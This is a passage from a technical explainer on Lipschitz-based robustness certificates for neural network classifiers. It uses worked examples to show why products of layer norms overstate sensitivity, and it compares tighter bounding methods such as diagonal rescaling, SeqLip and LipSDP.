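If h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden numbers, the logits are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ + 0.2, and their difference is 2h₂ − 0.2. The classes tie when h₂ is 0.1, which happens when the second input is 0.1, whatever the first input is. The decision boundary is therefore a straight line. Its nearest point to (1, 0.5) is (1, 0.1), where both logits equal 2.1, so the true distance to the boundary is 0.4.

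The certificate is correct but covers only half the distance, because the first layer doubles the coordinate that raises both logits equally.

### Why the margin and L alone cannot prove more

No formula that uses only the margin and the Lipschitz constant could have certified a radius of 0.3 here, because a second network with the same margin and constant changes class at a smaller distance. Suppose its logits are 2.5 − 2t and 1.7 + 2t, where t is the distance the input has moved in one particular direction, and movement in other directions has no effect. The margin at the starting point is 0.8. The logits move at a rate of √(2² + 2²) = 2√2, so L is also 2√2. Both logits equal 2.1 at t = 0.2, and the class changes beyond that point.

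A formula that uses only the margin and L must give both networks the same radius, and any radius above 0.2 would be false for the second network. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in general, using a function that lowers the leading logit and raises its rival, each by half the margin, at the fastest rate L allows. They conclude that the guarantee is "tight if only the Lipschitz property is known".

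Tightness in this sense concerns the worst network with a given L. For a particular network, more information can still prove a larger radius.

Brau and colleagues describe networks in which the certificate is exact. With two classes, the two logits can be replaced by a single score that is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, its absolute value at any input is a lower bound on the distance from that input to the boundary. The bound is exact if the score changes at a rate of 1 along the shortest path to the boundary, and too small if it changes more slowly. Researchers have designed signed distance classifiers, in which the absolute value of the score equals the distance to the boundary, so that the certificate is the length of the smallest adversarial change.

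### Other distances

The p-norm of a change raises the absolute difference in each coordinate to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It gives the sum of absolute differences for p = 1 and Euclidean distance for p = 2, and it approaches the maximum-coordinate distance as p grows without limit. If L is the Lipschitz constant for a given p-norm, then

certified radius = logit margin / (2^(1/q) × L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

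The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for p = 1, where q is infinite; √2 for p = 2; and 2 for maximum-coordinate distance, where q = 1. It varies because each distance measures the same logit change differently. Lowering the leader by m/2 and raising its rival by m/2 is a change of length m for p = 1, m/√2 for p = 2, and m/2 for maximum-coordinate distance.

In the general proof, the change in the gap is the dot product of the change in the logits and a vector with 1 for the leader, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality bounds this product by the p-norm of the change in the logits times the q-norm of the other vector. That q-norm is 2^(1/q), which gives the factor in the formula. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues present this proof as supplying what earlier work lacked, although Zhang and colleagues had stated and proved an equivalent formula in 2022.

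The table applies the formula to the worked example.

| Distance | Product of layer norms | Factor | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean | 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83 | √2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum-coordinate | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A Euclidean radius r also gives a guarantee for maximum-coordinate distance. If no coordinate of an input with n numbers changes by more than r/√n, the Euclidean change is at most r. In the worked example, n is 2, so the Euclidean radius of 0.2 covers every change of less than 0.14 in each coordinate, compared with 0.1 from the direct calculation. Both guarantees are valid, so a user can take the larger one. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, √n is about 55, so the converted guarantee allows each colour value to change by only about 1/55 of the Euclidean radius.

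### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The √2 formula allows for the worst pair of logits the last layer could produce. Since the last layer's weights are known, the calculation can use the actual pair instead.

Let h be the list of numbers that enters the last layer. The logit of class i is the dot product of h with the i-th row of the last weight matrix, wᵢ, plus a bias. If y is the predicted class and j a rival, the gap between their logits is

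(w_y − w_j) · h + a constant.

A change in h therefore changes the gap by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the length of that change. Write L′ for the product of the constants of all layers before the last. An input change of length r then changes the gap by at most L′ × ‖w_y − w_j‖ × r. The class cannot change while this is less than the gap, which gives

certified radius = the smallest value, over all rivals j, of (logit of y − logit of j) / (L′ × ‖w_y − w_j‖).

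Tsuzuku and colleagues state this pairwise version next to the one with √2 and use it to compute the certified radii in their experiments.

The pairwise radius is never smaller than the earlier one. The vector w_y − w_j is the product of the transposed last weight matrix and a second vector, which has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, and a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer. It can be much smaller for similar classes, whose rows are nearly the same.

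Suppose the network that classifies the cat picture has a first layer of norm 3 and a last layer of norm 2, and gives "truck" a logit of 2.5. If the last layer's rows for "cat" and "dog" differ by a vector of length 1, ruling out "dog" gives a radius of 1.2/(3 × 1) = 0.4. If the rows for "cat" and "truck" differ by a vector of length 2, ruling out "truck" gives 1.7/(3 × 2), or about 0.28. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.28, which is twice the 0.14 from the earlier formula. "Truck" limits the radius even though "dog" has the higher logit, so a program has to check every rival, not just the runner-up.

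The extra computation is small. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs of rows, but the distances between them depend only on the weights, so they can be computed once and reused for every input.

In the worked example, the pairwise version gives the same radius. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ by (0, 2), which has length 2, so the radius is 0.8/(2 × 2) = 0.2. Adding (10, 0) to both rows makes them (11, 1) and (11, −1). Both logits rise by 10h₁, so the gap between them and the predicted class stay the same for every input. But the norm of the last layer rises from √2 to 11√2, and the radius from the formula with √2 falls from 0.2 to 0.018. The pairwise radius stays at 0.2 because subtracting one row from the other cancels the addition.

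### Using gradients near the input

The pairwise version still multiplies separate bounds for all layers but the last, and it holds for all inputs. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) instead derives a lower bound for each input on the size of the change needed to alter its class. According to Brau and colleagues, the formula for this bound divides by the largest gradient of the difference between two logits. The gradient is the list of slopes with respect to each input coordinate, and its Euclidean length is the steepest slope in any direction.

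Let G be the maximum gradient norm of the logit gap between the predicted class and one rival, over all points within a distance R of the input. Within that distance, the gap shrinks by at most G per unit of distance, so the rival cannot win within a distance of gap/G or R, whichever is smaller. The limit R is necessary because G does not bound the gradient further away. Every choice of R gives a valid radius, so one can try several and keep the largest result. With more than two classes, the smallest radius over all rivals applies.

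In the worked example, the gap is twice the second input, minus 0.2, when that input is positive. Its gradient there is (0, 2), which has length 2. When the second input is negative, the gap is constant and its gradient is zero. G is therefore 2 for every R, and if R is at least 0.4, the certified radius is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which equals the true distance. Since the slope never exceeds 2 anywhere, the improvement over 0.2 comes entirely from treating the difference of the logits as one function.

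Restricting the neighbourhood matters more when the slope varies. Suppose a classifier has a single input x, the gap is 1 − x², and the input is x = 0. The gap gets steeper without limit as x grows, so it has no global Lipschitz constant and the global formula certifies nothing. Within a distance R of 0, the slope is at most 2R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and 1/(2R). The best choice, R = 0.71, certifies a radius of 0.71, while the true distance at which the class changes is 1.

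The gradient at the input would be misleading because it is zero at x = 0, which suggests that no change could matter. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that measuring the slope at the input gives a false sense of security, and that a certificate needs an upper bound on the slopes around it.

Such an upper bound is hard to obtain for a deep network, because the gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, and a neighbourhood can contain a huge number of combinations of active ReLUs. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that Hein and Andriushchenko give their guarantee only for networks with one hidden layer. The product bound is cruder but works for any depth.

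Hein and Andriushchenko also used their analysis to design a training penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regularisation functional. They report that it made neural networks and kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, more robust with little or no loss of accuracy.

### A large margin alone proves nothing

Doubling the weights and biases of a network's last layer doubles its margins without making its predictions harder to change. In the worked example, the logits go from 2.5 and 1.7 to 5.0 and 3.4, so the margin rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The norm of the last layer also doubles, which raises the product of the norms from 2√2 to 4√2. The certified radius is 1.6 / (√2 × 4√2) = 1.6/8 = 0.2, the same as before. The true distance stays at 0.4, because equal logits remain equal after doubling.

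The biases have to double as well. Doubling only the weights would give logits of 5.0 and 3.2 and move the boundary from 0.1 to 0.05, producing a different classifier.

The softmax probability of the first class does change, from 69% in the original network to 83% in the doubled one. Multiplying the last layer by 10 instead would raise it to 99.97%. All three networks assign the same class to every input, so a high probability is no evidence of robustness either.

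Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change the certified radius of a ReLU network without biases, because it scales the logit margin and the product bound by the same factor. Multiplying every layer of a 50-layer network of this kind by 0.9 reduces both the bound and the margin to about 0.5% of their former values. To increase the radius, training must therefore raise the margin relative to the bound.

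On the CIFAR-10 image in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Brau and colleagues found the 0.07 distance by plotting the margin on a plane through the image, so the nearest boundary could be even closer in a direction outside that plane. The certified radius comes from a proof that covers every direction.

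A drop this steep requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 103. With that constant, certifying a radius of 0.24 for ResNet-56 would require a margin of about 35.

Rescaling makes the margins comparable. Dividing ResNet-56's logits by 103 would leave all its predictions unchanged and reduce its margin from 10.2 to about 0.10, compared with about 0.34 for the other network. ResNet-56's rescaled margin could be even smaller, because 103 is only the smallest constant consistent with the observed drop.

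## Why the product overstates a network's sensitivity

In the worked example, the product bound was exact. When both hidden units are on, the two layers together act as the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose norm, 2√2, equals the product of the layers' norms. The bound is rarely this tight for trained networks. The true Lipschitz constant reaches the product only if a change to some input can point, at every layer, in the direction that layer stretches most, while the activation functions between the layers are at their steepest. This can fail in several ways, even in networks small enough to check by hand.

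### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose we keep the first layer of the worked example, which doubles the first coordinate, and replace the second with a layer that doubles the second coordinate. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 4. But the network doubles each coordinate only once, so the true constant is 2. Ten such pairs in a row have a product of about a million and a true constant of 1,024.

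The error is worse when one layer undoes another. If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the pair leaves every vector unchanged. The pair's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 10 × 10 = 100. In general, the norm of a square matrix times the norm of its inverse equals the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, because the norm of the inverse is one divided by the smallest singular value of the original.

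*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) extends this case to any number of layers. It considers networks without activation functions whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity, so the output always equals the input. It proves that the product is 1, and therefore exact, only when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. The product is at least as large as the largest condition number among the layers, so a single layer with a condition number of 1,000 makes the bound at least 1,000 times too large. The paper leaves out activation functions here to isolate the effect of the matrices, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that have them.

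A ReLU between two layers can only partly realign directions, because for a very small change to the input, it either passes on a coordinate of the change or sets it to zero. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much this can improve the alignment between the direction in which one layer's output is longest and the direction that the next layer stretches most, if the two are random and unrelated. The dot product of the two directions, as unit vectors, measures their alignment. In a wide layer it is close to zero, because its positive and negative terms cancel. Alignment is greatest when the ReLU switches off every unit with a negative term, or every unit with a positive one. The remaining terms then add up to about 1/π, or 0.32, in absolute value.

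If neighbouring layers are independent and each stretches one direction far more than all others, every ReLU layer makes the product at least about π times too large. A network with five weight matrices has four ReLU layers, so its product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. In trained networks, neighbouring layers are not independent and their second-largest singular values are not negligible. Scaman and Virmaux therefore treat a factor of π per ReLU layer as the most that their correction for misaligned layers could reduce the product.

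### Units that are never on together

Kuang and colleagues give a two-step network in which the product is infinitely too large:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the product is 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive. This makes z equal to 0 for every x, so the true constant is 0.

A milder case is the formula x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which writes the identity as a network with two hidden units. One unit is on for positive x and the other for negative x. The weights into the units are 1 and −1, as are the weights out of them. Each weight matrix therefore has norm √2, and the product of the norms is 2. The product would equal the network's Lipschitz constant if both units could be on at once, but they never are, and the true constant is 1. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute the identity, but their product bound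 is 1,024.

Which units can be on together depends on what the earlier layers can output. In another example from Kuang and colleagues, with thresholds of 4 and 5 chosen here for illustration, a number h from an earlier layer enters the formula

z = 1,000,000 × ReLU(1 − ReLU(h − 4)).

The value of z is a million when h is below 4, falls to zero as h goes from 4 to 5, and stays at zero for larger h. If some inputs give h a value between 4 and 5, the network can amplify changes in h by a factor of a million. If no input does, z never changes. The weights in this formula are the same in both cases, so one has to study the earlier layers to find out which case applies.

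Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices. The hard part in their proof is finding the set of active units that amplifies a change in the input the most. A layer of 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets. The product bound needs no such search, but it also covers sets of active units that no input can produce.

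### Biases

The product of the layer norms does not depend on the biases, but the biases determine where each unit switches on, and so whether the steep regions of different units overlap.

Kuang and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional matrices, the product bound is exact for a single layer made of a square weight matrix followed by biases and activation functions. An invertible square matrix can produce any list of numbers, so some input puts every activation function at its steepest point at once. The bound is also exact if the activation functions come before the matrix.

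The bound can be arbitrarily loose when a network has a weight matrix on both sides of the activation functions. For both ReLU and tanh, Kuang and colleagues constructed networks with one input, d hidden units and one output whose product of norms grows in proportion to d. By changing only the biases, they could move the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to d.

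In one example, a ReLU network has one input x, one output and 100 hidden units. All weights into the hidden units are 1, and the weights out of them alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight matrix has norm √100 = 10, so the product is 100. If every bias is 1, neighbouring units cancel and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the 50 units with outgoing weight −1 switch on when x passes −1, and the other 50 switch on when x passes 1. Between these two points only the first 50 are on, so the slope is −50. Changing the biases alone therefore raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 50, while the product stays at 100.

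The true Lipschitz constant can vary even more in networks that use sine as the activation function. With all biases at zero, the waves add up and the product equals the true constant. If the biases instead shift every second wave by half a cycle, neighbouring waves cancel and the true constant becomes 0.

A method that uses only the weights gives the same bound whatever the biases are, so the bound must hold for the worst biases. Kuang and colleagues point out that this also limits methods based on semidefinite programming, an optimisation technique that can otherwise close part of the gap between the product and the network's true sensitivity.

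### Rescaling

Rescaling a single hidden unit can change the product of the layers' norms, although doubling all the weights of one layer and halving those of the next does not. For any positive number c, ReLU(c × a) equals c × ReLU(a), so multiplying the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit by c and dividing the weights coming out of it by c doesn't affect the network's output.

In the worked example, the weights into the second hidden unit are (0, 1) and the weights out of it are 1 and −1. With c = 100, they become (0, 100), 0.01 and −0.01. The norm of the first layer rises from 2 to 100, while the norm of the second stays at √2. The product therefore rises from 2.83 to 141, and the certified radius from the formula with √2 falls from 0.2 to 0.004. The logits stay the same for every input, and the nearest input with a different class is still 0.4 away.

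A larger c would make the product even larger. Kuang and colleagues state as a theorem that the function computed by any ReLU network can also be computed by networks with arbitrarily large products. The product therefore depends on which weights represent the function, whereas the true Lipschitz constant depends only on the function.

Training does not normally produce scales as uneven as these, but rescaling can still lower the product. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three weight matrices and 100 units in each hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The product of its layers' norms was 26.78. By searching for the best scale for each hidden unit, they reduced the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming took almost five minutes and gave a bound of 17.88. Rescaling therefore achieved a little over half of the reduction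 that semidefinite programming did. How much of the gap between the product and the true Lipschitz constant it closed is unknown, because 17.88 is also only an upper bound on that constant.

### Product bounds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet

Published bounds for AlexNet span four orders of magnitude, mainly because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues listed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three dense layers. Multiplying them gives about 16,000 for the convolutional layers and about 790,000 for all eight layers. These products leave out the factors for the original network's contrast-normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs.

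Scaman and Virmaux obtained a Lipschitz bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, and they mention that they used different weights from Szegedy and colleagues. With that bound, even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtained only 2.51 × 10³ for AlexNet, but this figure cannot be compared with 3.62 × 10⁷. It covers the network only up to the last convolutional layer, omitting the three dense layers. It also applies to trained weights from the MatConvNet software library, for a version of AlexNet without the contrast-normalisation layers. Different weights can give a layer a very different norm. For the fourth convolutional layer, Zou and colleagues found a norm of 13.4, compared with the 7.5 that Szegedy and colleagues reported.

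The bound also depends on the scale of the input. The pixel values in the network that Zou and colleagues studied run from 0 to 255. If we measured changes to the same images on a scale from 0 to 1, each change would be 255 times smaller, and the bound would rise from 2,510 to about 640,000 even though the network would be no more sensitive.

For GoogLeNet, a deeper image network, Zou and colleagues obtained a bound of 9.67 × 10¹², again for the convolutional layers only. This is almost four billion times larger than AlexNet's bound because it is a product of more factors. GoogLeNet has 21 factors between 2.2 and 7.6, with a geometric mean of about 4.2. AlexNet's five factors are larger on average, with a geometric mean of about 4.8.

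### Sampled ratios are only lower bounds

To measure how much the networks amplify differences between inputs, Zou and colleagues drew a million random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each pair, they divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio was 7.32 × 10⁻³ for AlexNet and 4.84 × 10⁻² for GoogLeNet. The product bound is about 340,000 times as large as this ratio for AlexNet and about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large for GoogLeNet.

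They attribute the gap to two causes. The direction that a layer stretches most may be one that the layer before it cannot produce, and ReLU and max-pooling tend to bring points closer together. To test the effect of ReLU, they removed it from both networks and repeated the measurement. The largest ratio rose by a factor of 12 for AlexNet and about 23,000 for GoogLeNet.

However, these comparisons exaggerate how loose the bounds are, because the sampled ratios are far below the true constants. No pair of inputs can have a ratio above the Lipschitz constant, so the largest ratio in a sample is a lower bound on the constant, and it can be much too low if the inputs are far apart. The function sin(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its values never differ by more than 2, so two inputs at a distance of 1 cannot have a ratio above 2. Two unrelated photographs are also far apart, and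 their ratio does not reflect steep changes in the network's output that reverse between them.

Zou and colleagues therefore also measured AlexNet's steepest slope at individual images. Close to a given image, the set of active units usually stays the same, so the network acts like a single matrix. They computed this matrix by deleting the rows and columns of inactive units and multiplying the layers together. Its largest singular value is the steepest slope at the image. Over 500 random photographs, the largest value was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio between pairs. The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 1.44, so the product bound of 2,510 is at most about 1,700 times too large. The ratio of 340,000 from the image pairs greatly overstated the gap.

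The 1.44 figure is also a lower bound, since other images may have steeper slopes. Zou and colleagues consider it nearly exact because 50 photographs from a single class covered about the same range of slopes as all 500, while images of random noise had smaller slopes. That is reasonable evidence about typical photographs, but it doesn't rule out rare inputs with much steeper slopes.

### How the gap changes with depth, training and width

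When a network has only two inputs, a fine grid can cover the whole input space and closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux used such a grid to measure how much the product of the layer norms overestimates this constant for ReLU networks with 20 units per layer, trained to fit a smooth random surface.

| Layers | Product bound | Largest slope on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
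| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true Lipschitz constant hardly changes between four and seven layers, while the product of the layer norms grows ninefold. The seven-layer network has more than twice the product of the five-layer network but a slightly smaller constant. Comparing the products of networks with different depths can therefore give the wrong answer about which network is more sensitive.

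Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the product together with a lower bound in much larger networks. For the lower bound, they computed the steepest slope at each training example and took the largest. They estimate that doing this for every ImageNet training image, at a single point in training, would take almost as much computation as training the network. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, they used 200,000 images and found that the product exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training, which is what 50 layers give if each contributes a factor of 3.5.

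They argue that the true constant, at least for inputs similar to the data, is close to the lower bound. In one test, they trained a small classifier with two inputs and three classes. The product was 389.1, and the lower bound from the training examples was 135.8. The steepest slope among a million points spread over the whole input region was 144.2. The training examples gave a good estimate because they lay close to the boundaries between classes, where the slopes were steepest.

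A million points cannot cover the space of possible image inputs, so for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the researchers looked where steep slopes seemed most likely. They took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them into a million new ones. The slopes at the blends were higher, but by less than a factor of two. This makes it unlikely that the slopes at ordinary images come close to the product bound. It is weaker evidence about inputs that are neither photographs nor blends of photographs. Even when a network has only two inputs, the data points can miss the steepest place. In the ten-layer network of Scaman and Virmaux, the largest slope was 10.0 at a data point and 17.1 on the grid.

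Khromov and Singh also tracked both bounds while training fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset of one-dimensional signals. The table shows the factor by which each bound grew between the start and the end of training.

| Units per hidden layer | Growth of the lower bound | Growth of the product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

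The difference between the two bounds grew rapidly during training, as Khromov and Singh report, but the ratio between them grew by only about 5% in the narrower network and shrank to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one. Training therefore made these networks steeper without making the product much looser in relative terms. A steeper network does not necessarily have smaller certified radii, because larger weights can also raise the logit margins.

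The width experiments used convolutional networks with different numbers of channels, trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Both bounds rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit all their training data, then fell as the networks became wider. The error on new images followed the same pattern. So the product can reflect real differences between networks of similar design, even if its value is far too large.

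### What a small certified radius means

In the ten-layer network above, the product is 1,126 times the true Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius is 1,126 times smaller than the true constant would give. Even the true constant can give a radius smaller than the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, as it did in the worked example.

A lower bound cannot replace the product in a certificate, even if it seems closer to the true constant, because the certified radii could be too long. In the two-input classifier of Khromov and Singh, the lower bound of 135.8 would give radii at least 6% longer than the true constant allows. For AlexNet, the largest ratio of output change to input change between pairs of images would give radii at least 200 times too long.

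A tiny certified radius is no evidence that a prediction is fragile. In the worked example, rescaling one hidden unit cut the radius from 0.2 to 0.004 without making any prediction easier to change. Finding out whether a prediction with such a small radius is fragile requires searching for an adversarial example or computing a tighter bound. Penalising the product during training can largely close the gap between it and the true Lipschitz constant, making the product a much better guide to the network's sensitivity.

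## Tighter bounds for a network that is already trained

After training, the only way to increase a network's certified radii is to find a smaller upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Methods for finding one use information that the layer norms leave out, such as how neighbouring layers align or which units can be active at the same time. Those that use more of it generally take longer to run.

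### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux's proof that computing the exact constant is NP-hard uses ReLU networks whose single output is the sum of their hidden units. The gradient of the output is then the sum of the active units' rows of incoming weights. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient over all the sets of active units that some input can produce. In the proof's networks, every set can occur, so computing the constant means finding which rows have the longest sum. Adding a long row can shorten the sum if it points against the others, so picking rows one at a time can miss the best set. Finding the best set is a form of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a standard NP-hard problem.

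The theorem concerns the worst case, so an exact search may still succeed on a small network, and an upper bound may still come close to the exact value on a large one.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows what the various methods gain:

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − c).

If c is 1, the slope is 0 for negative x, 3 between 0 and 1, and 2 beyond 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. If c is 0, both units switch on at the same point and the constant is 2. The weights into the hidden units are 3 and 1 and the weights out of them are 1 and −1, so the product of the norms is √10 × √2, or about 4.47, for both values of c.

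| Method | Bound for c = 1 | Bound for c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layer norms | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Diagonal rescaling | 4 | 4 |
| SeqLip | 3 | 3 |
| Semidefinite programming | 3 | 3 |
| Exact search | 3 | 2 |

### Diagonal rescaling

The cheapest improvement inserts positive diagonal matrices between the layers. For three weight matrices, the bound becomes

‖W₃D₂‖ × ‖D₂⁻¹W₂D₁‖ × ‖D₁⁻¹W₁‖.

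Every choice of D₁ and D₂ gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a smaller bound and stop at any time. For ReLU, choosing D₁ and D₂ amounts to rescaling the hidden units, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Kuang and colleagues show that the formula also holds for activation functions such as tanh, where rescaling would change the output. At any input, the slopes of a layer's activation functions form a diagonal matrix S. Diagonal matrices commute, so D⁻¹SD equals S and the inserted matrices cancel.

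In the network with one input, the best choice is D = diag(√3, 1). The weights into the hidden units become √3 and 1, and the weights out of them become √3 and −1. Each pair has Euclidean norm 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4.

In the earlier worked example with two inputs, rescaling can't improve the formula with √2, because the product of the norms already equals the network's Lipschitz constant. Rescaling does improve the pairwise version, which gave a radius of 0.2. With D = diag(2, 1), the first layer becomes the identity, so its norm falls from 2 to 1. The difference between the last layer's rows, (0, 2), doesn't change because its first entry is zero. The bound on how fast the gap between the logits can change therefore falls from 4 to 2, and the radius rises to 0.4, the true distance to the boundary. The best D depends on the pair of classes, so a classifier with ten classes needs up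 to 45 searches, but only once per network.

Kuang and colleagues' MNIST network had 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, so the search was over 200 scales. For a given margin, reducing the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 lengthens the certified radius by 22%. They also used a method called ECLipsE to obtain a semidefinite bound of 17.88, which lengthens the radius by 50% but took nine times as long to compute. They report that the two methods give almost the same bound in other cases, such as when the network was trained with an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight.

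### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip accounts for how well neighbouring layers are aligned. For two weight matrices, it computes the largest norm of W₂SW₁ over all diagonal matrices S with entries between 0 and 1, the range of ReLU's slopes. In the network with one input, W₂SW₁ is 3s₁ − s₂, so the bound is 3, reached when the first unit is on and the second is off.

In a deeper network, a joint search over the slopes of all layers would take too long. SeqLip instead treats each activation layer separately:

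1. Write each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. This is its singular value decomposition.
2. Divide the stretch between the activation layers on either side, by giving each the square roots of the stretching factors. The first and last matrices have an activation layer on only one side, which gets the whole stretch.
3. For each activation layer, find the slopes that maximise the norm of the combined matrix around it.
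4. Multiply the maxima.

This captures the alignment of neighbouring layers but loses anything that depends on three or more layers at once.

The maximum in step 3 always occurs where every slope is 0 or 1, so searching a layer with 20 units exhaustively takes about a million trials. Scaman and Virmaux search exhaustively up to that size. For wider layers they use Greedy SeqLip, which increases the value step by step. Its result was within 1% of the exhaustive answer wherever they could check it. But the greedy search can stop short of the maximum and return a number that is too small, so its result is only an estimate and cannot support a certificate.

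In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip reduced the bound by a factor of 7.8, from 19,248 to 2,463, which was still 144 times the largest slope on the grid. The idealised factor of about π per activation layer would have reduced the bound by a factor of roughly 30,000 over nine layers. The greedy version lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000 in a ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST, and from 3.62 × 10⁷ to 5.45 × 10⁶ in AlexNet. For both of these networks, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which is a second reason why these figures are not guaranteed upper bounds.

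### Semidefinite programming

Diagonal rescaling uses only the fact that an activation function's slope lies between −1 and 1. It must therefore allow for the example's second unit adding to the first, which gives a bound of 3 + 1 = 4. ReLU's slope is never negative, so the second unit can only subtract. SeqLip uses this fact but has to search through the combinations of slopes. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses the same fact without such a search.

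LipSDP first turns the slope limits into a quadratic inequality. If a ReLU's input changes by v, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and v. Therefore a and a − v never have the same sign, and

a(a − v) ≤ 0.

For slopes between any α and β, the inequality is (a − αv)(a − βv) ≤ 0.

The next step combines these inequalities into a bound on the network. If x changes by δ in the example, the inputs of the two units change by 3δ and δ. Let a and b be the changes in their outputs, so that f changes by a − b. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

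9δ² − (a − b)² = (3δ − a − b)² + 4b² + 2a(3δ − a) + 6b(δ − b).

The first two terms on the right are squares, and the slope limits make the other two non-negative. So the left side is never negative, which proves the bound |a − b| ≤ 3|δ|. The proof does not use the threshold c, so the method cannot give the smaller constant of 2 that holds when c is 0.

The numbers 2 and 6 are called multipliers, and a computer finds them. For a candidate bound K, it searches for non-negative multipliers such that K²δ² − (a − b)² equals the sum of the slope terms, each times its multiplier, plus a quadratic expression that is never negative. A quadratic expression is never negative exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Standard software can find the multipliers that allow the smallest K.

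Using one multiplier for a whole layer makes the problem smaller but loosens the bound, in this example from 3 to 3.24. Kuang and colleagues point out that this version is also sensitive to the scales of the hidden units, whereas the version with one multiplier per unit is not. A third version links pairs of units by assuming that the difference between two units also obeys the slope limits. This assumption is false because, when one unit is on and the other is off, the same change in their inputs changes their outputs by different amounts. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per unit, which avoids such counterexamples.

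LipSDP's matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden unit. The MNIST network above needs 984 of each, which modern solvers can handle, but AlexNet has 150,528 inputs alone. ECLipsE uses the same inequalities but handles one layer at a time. After each layer, it defines a new measure of distance under which the change in that layer's output is no larger than the original change in the input. In the example, the measure after the first layer could be √((a − b)² + 4b²)/3. By the identity above, this never exceeds |δ|, and a − b is at most three times this measure. The next layer starts from this measure, so there are no separate hidden-layer norms to multiply. Because ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the next layer, its bound cannot be smaller than LipSDP's best. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE on their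 network.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes a cheaper technique, the loop transformation, as a bridge between the product and LipSDP. It splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. ReLU(x) is x/2 plus |x|/2, and the remainder |x|/2 has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. Two weight matrices with only a linear function between them act as a single matrix, so the bound becomes

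½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

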